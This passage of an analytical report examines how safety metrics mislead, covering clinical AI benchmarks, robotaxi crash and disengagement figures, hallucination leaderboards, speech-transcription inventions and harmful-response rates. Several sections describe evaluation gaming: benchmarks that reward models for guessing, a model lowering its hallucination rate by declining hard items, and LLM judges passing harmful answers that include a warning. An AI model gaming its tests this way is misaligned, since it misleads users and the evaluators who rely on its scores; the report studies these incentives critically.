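| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

HealthBench is a set of health questions from OpenAI, with criteria for grading the answers. The general models scored higher on all three tests, but Claude beat OpenEvidence by only 0.6 points on the exam, or three questions out of 500, compared with over 14 points on HealthBench.

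For the last test, twelve physicians rated answers to 100 queries without knowing which system had written them. Their ratings showed no significant difference in safety, and the researchers called the clinical tools "likely safe for routine use". But by the rule of three, a system with no severe failures in 100 queries could still have a severe-failure rate of up to 3%. UpToDate also declined to answer 19% of the queries, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models, and whether declining is safer depends on what the doctor does next.

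*First, do NOHARM*, the severity-weighted benchmark, produced the opposite order, with clinical tools ahead of general models. Too much else differed between the studies to conclude that severity weights reversed the ranking. In NOHARM, systems had to give a full plan for a difficult case and were penalised for every omission on a long list, while the NYU physicians gave overall ratings to answers to everyday queries. NOHARM also tested four clinical tools and a different set of general models. The instructions mattered too, since asking for complete recommendations helped the general models and hurt the clinical tools, although the clinical tools stayed ahead as a group. The findings on omissions also seem to conflict. Reviewers in the NYU study often noted safety-relevant omissions by OpenEvidence, whereas clinical tools had the fewest severe errors in NOHARM, where most severe errors were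 omissions.

A third comparison also favoured a clinical tool, OpenEvidence. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 physicians to compare pairs of anonymous answers to questions in their own specialty. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost.

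In both studies, the source of the queries favored the winners. The NYU queries came from doctors using a GPT system at the hospital, and those in the later study came from OpenEvidence's own users. People may bring different questions to different tools, and developers tune a tool for the questions it gets. But this can't fully explain the results, because Feng and colleagues also used HealthBench questions and OpenEvidence still won, by a smaller margin. The NYU team had AI models grade the HealthBench answers, whereas Feng and colleagues had physicians compare them side by side.

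Commercial interests complicate both results. Spichak reports that OpenEvidence called on Nature Medicine to retract the NYU study and alleged that its authors had wanted access to OpenEvidence's system to build a competing product. Oermann stood by the results and said the authors had disclosed their interests as required. OpenEvidence ran the data collection for the study that favoured its system, and paid the physicians. Only 1.2% of the physicians it emailed completed the survey. The study's authors don't work for the company, though, and an independent statistician analysed the data without knowing which system was which.

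A hospital can't use these results to rank AI systems by safety. A physician may prefer an answer simply because it seems more complete, and Feng and colleagues found that longer answers tended to get higher accuracy ratings. Neither their win rates nor the NYU averages measure how often an answer would have injured someone.

### Evidence from clinics

The best argument for clinical use comes from studies of care, not exams. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) examined AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's decisions during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Across nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

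These results bear much more directly on readiness than a MedQA score does, because real clinicians were treating real patients. They also depended partly on how Penda introduced the model. Penda had already tried fixed decision trees, which couldn't handle the variety of its patients, and an earlier AI assistant. It then redesigned the process so that the tool would intervene at key decisions without sending staff too many alerts, and worked with clinicians to get them to use it. A clinic that installed the same model without doing this might see no benefit.

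OpenAI took part in the study, so an independent replication would be valuable. Errors could also fall without harm falling by as much. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, thinks there is not yet enough evidence that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. Adam Rodman, a physician and co-author of the NOHARM paper, replies that nobody expects a reference work to improve outcomes. His reply seems fair for a tool that looks up drug doses, but less so for one that tells a patient whether to go to hospital.

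### What an exam score can support

A low exam score is more informative than a high one. A model that can't answer written questions about asthma is unlikely to give good advice to someone having an attack, so a developer can use the exam to reject weak models before running more expensive tests with people. A high score justifies running those tests. Once several models score above 90%, small differences in their scores are little help in choosing between them.

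Developers could learn more from the same exam by having doctors mark the questions where a wrong answer would be dangerous, and reporting the results on those questions separately. This would show whether Gemini's 13 mistakes were trivial or potentially fatal. But if doctors marked 50 of the 500 questions and a model got them all right, its true error rate on such questions could still be as high as 6%.

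The marked questions would still test the model alone, given all the relevant facts. A hospital that wants a second opinion for its doctors should measure their decisions with and without the model, as Penda did. A chatbot that patients use at home should be tested with ordinary people who have to explain their own symptoms and decide what to do about them.

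## What do miles per crash and disengagement rates show about automated driving?

Companies that build automated cars have mainly offered two averages as evidence of safety, the distance driven per disengagement (when a human takes over) and the distance driven per crash. Disengagement rates are of very little use for judging danger. Crash rates are much better evidence, and for one company, Waymo, they now show fairly convincingly that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets. But neither figure includes dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet led to a crash.

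### Disengagements

Since 2014, California has required companies that test automated cars to report disengagements every year. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) describes a disengagement as an incident in which the safety driver takes control because of a technology failure or some other concern. The latest reports cover the year to November 2025.

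Dividing miles by disengagements gives a figure that makes companies easy to rank, although the department says it did not design the reports for comparing them. Suppose two companies each test the same software for 100,000 miles. The first tests on quiet suburban roads, where the software gets into difficulty ten times. Its drivers wait as long as they dare and take over in five of those cases, so the company reports 20,000 miles per disengagement. The second tests downtown, where the software gets into difficulty 100 times. Its cautious drivers take over every time, and another 100 times when they didn't need to, so the company reports 500 miles per disengagement. The first company looks 40 times better with the same software, partly because its drivers take more risks.

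The reports also leave out simulation, testing in other states, and systems that need constant human supervision, such as Tesla's. Companies don't have to report disengagements in commercial service either, so a company's figure could get worse simply because it moved its best cars out of testing.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* (2026) announced new rules on 28 April 2026. In February, the department had proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports of more specific events. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that companies must now provide data on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. These events depend less than disengagements do on how nervous the safety driver is. Immobilisations matter because a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance can cause harm without a collision.

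Hard braking is more ambiguous, because a car may brake hard to avoid a child or in response to a harmless shadow. The February proposal counted hard braking only on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, which would exclude most school zones.

Companies must also complete 50,000 test miles at each phase before deploying light vehicles, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). That is too few miles to learn much about injury risk. According to data in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), human drivers have about 1.5 injury crashes per million miles on city streets. A system with ten times that rate would still have nearly an even chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash.

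### What counts as a crash

Miles per crash depends heavily on the definition of a crash. The figures below are for human drivers on city streets where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways. The first row comes from Teoh and colleagues and the others from Waymo's safety page, so the years and areas differ somewhat.

| Kind of crash | Crashes per million miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the police | 4.06 | 246,000 |
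| Airbag deploys in any vehicle involved | 1.61 | 621,000 |
| Airbag deploys in the driver's own vehicle | 1.06 | 943,000 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 4.8 million |

If a company counted only airbag crashes in its own cars and compared them with police-reported crashes, its cars would look almost four times as safe as they were.

Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it should compare its rate with the second figure. If it used the first, a fleet with an average crash rate would appear to crash nearly 80% more often than average.

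Uneven crash reporting also makes automated fleets look worse in comparisons with human drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Companies running automated cars, however, have had to report crashes under a federal order since 2021, and the order initially covered any physical contact. Teoh and colleagues judged that 78% of the 736 incidents they analysed were too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the reporting threshold for minor damage, so a fall in total reports after that date doesn't mean the cars improved.

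### Tesla's figures

Tesla's driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), require a human to watch the road. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot. The company gave a US average of one crash every 702,000 miles, which makes Autopilot look nine times as safe.

Critics object that people use Autopilot mostly on freeways, which have no junctions and few pedestrians. Suppose drivers crash once every two million miles on freeways and once every 500,000 miles on other roads, and a driver-assistance system doesn't change either rate. If 90% of the miles driven with the system are on freeways, compared with 30% of all miles, drivers using it will go 2.4 times as far between crashes as the average driver.

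Tesla also counts mainly crashes that set off an airbag or another restraint, while police records include many milder ones. Tesla's cars are newer than average too. The transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted earlier Tesla data for road type and drivers' ages, and most of Autopilot's apparent advantage over driving a Tesla without it disappeared.

In November 2025, Tesla began publishing a separate comparison for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), claiming about seven times fewer major collisions than the US average. This figure still measures the car and an attentive human together. If the driver takes over just before the car runs a red light, the mistake doesn't appear in the crash rate. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the system had run red lights or entered the wrong lane.

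### Waymo's figures

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Its researchers, Kusano and colleagues, have compared the cars with human drivers in peer-reviewed papers. Their 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments*. On its safety page, Waymo applies the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026.

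| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published reductions, and the intervals reflect only chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes. They leave out uncertainty about the human benchmark, which could matter more. Even so, the pattern is reassuring, because Waymo's advantage is at least as large for serious injuries as for injuries in general. It also extends to people outside the car, with 93% fewer pedestrian crashes causing injury.

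Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, independently reached a similar conclusion. They read the companies' descriptions of incidents from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, rather than adjusting the human figures for under-reporting. Waymo had 64 such incidents over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval 60–75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68–89%). Seven of the 64 had unknown severity, but if all had caused injuries, the injury rate would still have been about 72% lower. The study is a preprint, and deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective.

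The two studies agree more closely on the reductions than on the human crash rates used to calculate them. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo corrects for under-reporting, which raises its benchmark by a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference probably arises because Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and crash-prone.

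Waymo also counts more of its own crashes as causing injury than the other study does, with 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco versus 0.31. Comparing Waymo's higher figure for itself with the lower human figure would be unfair to Waymo, because its figure includes minor injuries that police records often miss. Even so, Waymo's rate would be 47% lower than the human rate. The choice of benchmark alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole reduction.

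Injuries fell partly because nobody was in the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes, which left fewer people to hurt. Empty cars can't explain the whole reduction, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes.

These results apply to Waymo's cars on ordinary streets in a few mostly warm cities. *Data*, an Arizona news report, reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how the cars handle construction sites. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate comparable rates. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it makes Waymo safer than the traffic around it, but not necessarily safer than a sober, attentive driver.

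### Deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths. At the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, human-driven vehicles would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars have been involved in at least two. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing someone in another car. In September 2025, according to *Data*, a motorcyclist rear-ended a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled.

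Waymo doesn't appear to have caused either crash, but the human figure also includes vehicles that others ran into. Two crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.2 to 7.2 crashes over that distance, so Waymo's rate could still be as high as the human rate. Waymo's mileage is close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that figure assumed a test with no deaths.

Serious injuries have fallen by 95%, but deaths may not have fallen as much. Both fatal crashes seem to meet Waymo's definition of "serious injury or worse", which would make them two of the three in the table. Fatal crashes would then be a much larger share of Waymo's serious crashes than of human drivers', although three crashes are too few to establish a pattern.

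Waymo has also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the car that started them, and 82% when it replaced the other car. This makes a reduction in deaths plausible, but the result depends on how accurate the simulation is, and it omits any new kind of fatal crash that the software might cause.

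### The Cruise collision

In September 2023, Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, publicised a comparison in which its cars, over their first million driverless miles, had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

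Exponent, an engineering firm hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise's cars were designed to move out of traffic after some collisions, which is sensible except when someone is under the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive human would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

The dragging made the woman's injuries worse, but the crash rate would be the same if the car had stayed put. Either way, the incident counts as one crash with a serious injury, and a human driver started it.

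California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, calling the cars unsafe and accusing Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had played the video but had not pointed out the dragging, and that internet problems may have stopped officials from seeing it. Cruise accepted the firm's conclusions and recalled 950 cars to change their software. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service that December.

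The false report also matters for crash statistics, because researchers rely on companies' own reports to NHTSA and would find it hard to discover a missing detail like the dragging.

### Stopped school buses

In most of the US, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In 2025, Waymo's cars in Atlanta and Austin repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past, in one Austin incident while a student was still crossing. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that it had designed the software not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles, so the software could treat a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus as in the way and make it drive on.

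Waymo received 12 citations in less than two months. It updated the software by 17 November, and in December it announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles. The company said that there had been no collisions and that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus.

The violations continued, and by late January 2026 the Austin school district had documented 23 and Atlanta's schools nine, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Both districts had asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school. On 12 January, one car stopped and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the school bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to preliminary findings by federal crash investigators reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after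 hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus. Human drivers break this law too, and the number of violations alone doesn't show whether Waymo's cars do it more often.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the recall had worked. The review covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The review does not establish that the fix failed. The incidents may have had several causes, since better software would not have corrected the remote assistant's answer.

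Waymo's safety chief said in January that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. If "thousands" means 2,000, the cars would have had 40,000 encounters in 20 school weeks, and 40 violations would mean a success rate of 99.9%. That rate doesn't show how likely a child was to be in the road during the other 0.1%, which a parent would want to know. None of the known violations caused a collision, so they didn't add to Waymo's crash rate either.

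The same problem with averages arises in a crash near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. A child ran into the road from behind a stopped vehicle, and a Waymo braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. She had minor injuries. Waymo said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. This seems to compare how quickly the two would brake, but a careful driver might already have been going slower because there were children and double-parked cars around. NHTSA is investigating, among other things, whether the car behaves appropriately near schools at such times.

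### Do fewer injuries settle the matter?

Supporters of deployment think the overall record should count most. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers*, the head of an association of state highway-safety offices complains that people expect automated cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. In March 2026, Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days. The company also cites a RAND model in which deploying cars only slightly safer than humans prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones.

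Teoh and colleagues point out that extra traffic could cancel some of the benefit. But at 18% of the human injury-crash rate, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before injuries rose. A robotaxi trip that replaces a train journey still adds risk, however good the car is.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a lower total is not enough, and that a company must also avoid driving that would count as negligent in a human, fix repeated failures, and not shift risk onto vulnerable people. The law already treats human drivers this way. Someone who passes a stopped school bus gets a ticket even after 30 years without a crash. If a robotaxi drags a pedestrian because of an avoidable fault, it's little comfort to her that the company's cars have spared other people.

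Koopman's objection is strongest when the company can fix the failure without giving up the benefit. For example, a car can stop for school buses and still avoid crashes at junctions. In such cases, a regulator can demand the fix and leave the cars on the road, which both sides could accept.

The disagreement is sharper when the fix doesn't work and the only option left is to stop the service, even for a few hours a day. On Waymo's figures for Austin, human drivers have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.52. If every passenger switched to a human-driven car during school travel hours, there would be about 2.7 more injury crashes per million miles, most of them minor. The district has to weigh those crashes against the chance that a Waymo passing a school bus kills a child, a risk which no one has measured and which the children at the bus stop didn't choose to take.

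## What does a hallucination rate say about safety?

The hallucination rate, the language-model counterpart to miles per crash, is the share of a model's outputs that contain invented or unsupported statements under a stated test. A high rate is a good reason to distrust a model, but it shows little about how much harm the inventions do, because most tests count a wrong film date the same as a wrong drug dose. The rate also depends heavily on the denominator. On one current leaderboard, the same set of one model's answers gives a rate of 22% with one denominator and 69% with another.

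### How the main leaderboards count

The word "hallucination" covers different failures. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, from faithfulness errors, which involve the user's text or instructions. Of the three best-known tests, one measures faithfulness and two measure factuality.

The faithfulness test comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations. Vectara gives each model more than 7,700 articles and asks for a short summary of each, using only the information in the article. Its detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. A summary can fail for including a true statement that isn't in the article, and it can pass while repeating the article's mistakes.

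Vectara's rate is the share of summaries that fail, so a summary with one unsupported detail counts the same as one with ten. Longer summaries also have more chances to fail. If each statement had a 1% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, a summary with five statements would fail about 5% of the time and one with 20 statements about 18%. Vectara leaves refusals out of the rate, so a model could lower it by declining to summarize the hardest articles. The company publishes each model's answer rate and average summary length to help readers notice these effects.

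OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single agreed answer. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. People usually quote accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, so "I don't know" lowers the score as much as a wrong answer does.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a harder set of 6,000 questions in six fields, including health and law. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The models can't search the web, and their instructions say that not answering is better than being wrong. A grading model sorts the responses into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. The hallucination rate is then:

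incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Because this formula leaves out correct answers, it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. That is different from the chance that any given answer is wrong.

| | Vectara | SimpleQA | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise an article | Answer a factual question | Answer an expert-level factual question |
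| Judge | Vectara's detection model | A language model | A language model |
| Usual figure | Failed summaries / summaries written | Correct answers / all questions | Wrong answers / questions not answered correctly |

### One model, several rates

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. In the current version of the leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. So it must have got about 22% of the questions wrong, and either declined the other 10% or got them partly right.

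| Wrong answers as a share of | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|
| All questions | 22% |
| Questions it attempted | 22–24% |
| Questions it didn't answer correctly | About 69% |

The 69% could be off by a few points because the published scores are rounded. Even so, the most accurate model on the leaderboard usually gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but its net score isn't in the top three, so its accuracy must be below 50%. Out of 100 questions, Fable gets 68 right and 22 wrong, while Argon gets fewer than 50 right and at most about four wrong. Someone who can't check the answers is probably safer with Argon, provided they can look elsewhere when it declines to answer. A researcher who checks every answer may prefer Fable because it is right more often.

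A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their net score. At the 2025 launch, a model that never answered would have scored zero and ranked fourth out of 36.

Rankings also differ between leaderboards. When Vectara introduced its current set of articles in late 2025, the newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller and older Google model, came first with 3.3%. Yet Google's search summaries got 91% of SimpleQA questions right after an upgrade to Gemini 3, up from 85% with Gemini 2. The search summaries can draw on web pages, so these figures don't compare the models alone, but a buyer who saw only one of them could misjudge Gemini 3.

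### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests like these partly cause the problem they measure. Suppose a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. On a test scored by accuracy, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Training a model to do well on such tests therefore teaches it to guess, as students do in exams that don't penalise wrong answers.

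Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations begin when a model learns from a large body of text and can't tell some false statements from facts, and that they persist because of how benchmarks are scored. They want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards, and think that adding more hallucination tests won't be enough. They seem right about the incentives. If ten prominent tests reward guessing and one penalises it, a developer still has more to gain from a model that guesses.

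One way to change the scoring is to choose a confidence level *t* and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right then expects to score:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model that wants the highest score should answer only when its confidence exceeds *t*. (The rule is the threshold probability for classifiers in another form.)

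| Confidence needed, *t* | Cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

The first row corresponds to ordinary accuracy and the second to the AA-Omniscience net score. At the 90% level, Fable would score 68 − 9 × 22 = −130 per 100 questions, while Argon would score no lower than about −40 even if it got nothing right. The comparison is a little unfair to Fable, which might have declined more questions if its instructions had specified such a large penalty.

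The rule only works well if a model's confidence is calibrated, since a model that is 95% confident in its mistakes will still make them. It also gives every wrong answer in a test the same penalty. A person settling a bet might accept an answer that is 60% likely to be right, while a parent measuring out medicine might want 99%, which implies a penalty of 99 points. For the score to measure harm, someone would have to set the penalty for each question according to what people would do with the answer.

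### Invented text in transcripts

Some researchers have graded hallucinations by the harm they could do. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia, through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. According to the summary in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of those inventions, 38% were harmful because they described violence, made up associations or implied false authority.

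That is roughly 130 transcripts with invented text, about 50 of them harmful, or one harmful transcript in every 260 overall. The 1% is an average, and the rate differs between speakers. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Koenecke and colleagues found more invented text in recordings with long pauses or weak vocal activity, so people who speak haltingly are probably at greater risk.

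Much of the work since then has focused on audio with no speech, where any text is invented. In a 2025 test cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts*, Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such clips. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found a rate of 86.9% for the same model in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. They cut this to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activations, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% with no such loss.

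Other speech models have the same fault. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found that several strong competitors wrote text for over 25% of files containing only noise, compared with 4.5% for its own system. Fixes also take time to reach users. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* describes Whisper as still the model in general use and notes that developers have trained other models on its transcripts, which can pass the fault on.

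The newer rates are far above 1%, but they come from clips with nothing to transcribe, so they don't mean that Whisper has got worse. A clinic would need to know how much silence its own recordings contain to estimate how often the fault would occur in them.

The newer tests also don't measure how harmful each invention is. Many of the inventions are repeated acknowledgements or phrases that sound like subtitles. A stray "thank you" in a medical transcript does no damage, but an invented drug allergy could. Removing 80% of inventions would remove 80% of the harm only if the fix worked equally well on harmless and harmful inventions. *Calm-Whisper* describes most inventions within speech as easy for a reviewer to recognise and filter out. That is plausible for nonsense, but a false sentence that fits the conversation is harder to notice and more likely to be believed.

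### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that Google displays above its search results. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that a start-up called Oumi tested them on the SimpleQA questions at the request of the New York Times. The summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. On 4,326 searches, that means about 650 wrong answers in October and about 390 in February.

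Over the same period, the answers became harder to check. The Decoder also reports that the linked sources did not support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February. The share of all answers that were both correct and verifiable from the links therefore fell from about 54% to 40%. After the upgrade, readers who trust the summary get a correct answer more often, but those who check the links can confirm fewer answers.

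Google said the study had "serious holes". Particle.news' *Study Says Google's AI Overviews Miss About 1 in 10 Answers* reports that the company pointed to problems in the benchmark. If some of the reference answers are wrong, Oumi will have marked some correct Overviews as mistakes. This affects the 91% figure more than the improvement, because Oumi used the same test both times. More broadly, people don't search mainly for the kind of obscure fact SimpleQA asks about, so the error rate on ordinary searches could be higher or lower.

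Search Engine Land multiplies the study's error rate by Google's 5 trillion searches a year and gets tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The arithmetic is correct, since 9% of about 570 million searches an hour is about 51 million. But the estimate assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question, and many Google users are just looking for a website. The true number is probably much lower, though still large. The 91% accuracy figure is also out of date, because Google launched Gemini 3.5 in May 2026, as The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) notes.

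None of these percentages measures how often the Overviews give dangerous advice. A wrong answer about the year a bridge opened and a wrong answer about whether two medicines are safe together would each count as one error out of the 4,326 answers. A test that requires one short answer is also poorly suited to health advice, which can be correct for most people and dangerous for someone with a particular condition. Measuring that danger would require doctors to grade the Overviews that people see when they search for symptoms and treatments.

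### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, offered hospitals a hallucination rate as evidence that its software was safe. The software drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used it, and the company had announced that it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. Pieces advertised a rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below one in 100,000 for "severe" ones, which is the same limit.

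The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have broken the state's consumer-protection law. He announced a settlement in September 2024. It requires Pieces to clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces said the settlement was not financial.

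Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and maintains that its advertised hallucination rate was accurate, a question the settlement did not resolve. The company told the HIPAA Journal that the agreement focused only on that rate and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The terms last five years, but the attorney general can end them after one.

Pieces's measure is better than the leaderboards' in one respect, because it counts severe errors separately. But a hospital can't interpret the rate without knowing its denominator. If one summary in 100,000 contained a severe hallucination, 54 of 5.4 million summaries would contain one. If the rate was one in 100,000 statements, and each summary contained 50 statements, the same summaries would contain about 2,700 severe hallucinations. A hospital would also need to know what counted as severe, and whether the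 company measured the rate before or after a clinician corrected the draft.

A rate this low is also very hard to demonstrate. By the rule of three, Pieces or an outside auditor would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the rate per summary was below one in 100,000. At five minutes per summary, this would take one physician 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Software could pick out suspicious summaries for the physician to read, but the result would then depend on how many severe hallucinations the software missed.

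Even a correct hallucination rate would not count omissions. A summary with no invented statements could still omit a patient's penicillin allergy and lead a doctor to prescribe the drug. Most severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark of medical advice were omissions. Summarising a record is a different task, so omissions may not account for most severe errors there. A hospital choosing such software should still ask how often it makes dangerous omissions and how often staff check the full record.

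## What does an average harmful-response rate say about a language model?

The harmful-response rate is the share of test prompts to which a language model gives an answer judged unsafe. Developers often publish the share of safe answers instead, as in "99% safe responses". The rate is useful for comparing versions of a model on the same test, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a model does, because it depends on which prompts the developer chose and, like accuracy, usually doesn't reflect how severe the harm is.

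### How a developer arrives at 99%

A developer writes a set of prompts and a policy that defines an unsafe answer. A judge, usually another language model, applies the policy to each of the tested model's answers, and the developer averages the verdicts over all categories of prompt. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) calls its policies "taxonomies", which are detailed guides to good and bad responses.

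The judge's errors can be as large as the measured rate of harmful responses. Suppose a model gives 20 unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts. If the judge misses half of them, the model's safety score is 99% instead of 98%. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has cautioned that a judge may pass a harmful answer just because it includes a warning, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) concludes that a safety claim can't be more reliable than the test it is based on.

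### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate, a public benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, weapons, suicide, defamation and intellectual property. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a system gets one of five grades overall and one for each hazard, based on the percentage of its answers that break the rules. Most grades depend on how that percentage compares with a reference, which MLCommons builds from the two best performers among small models that anyone can download. The last column below assumes that the reference breaks the rules in 2% of its answers.

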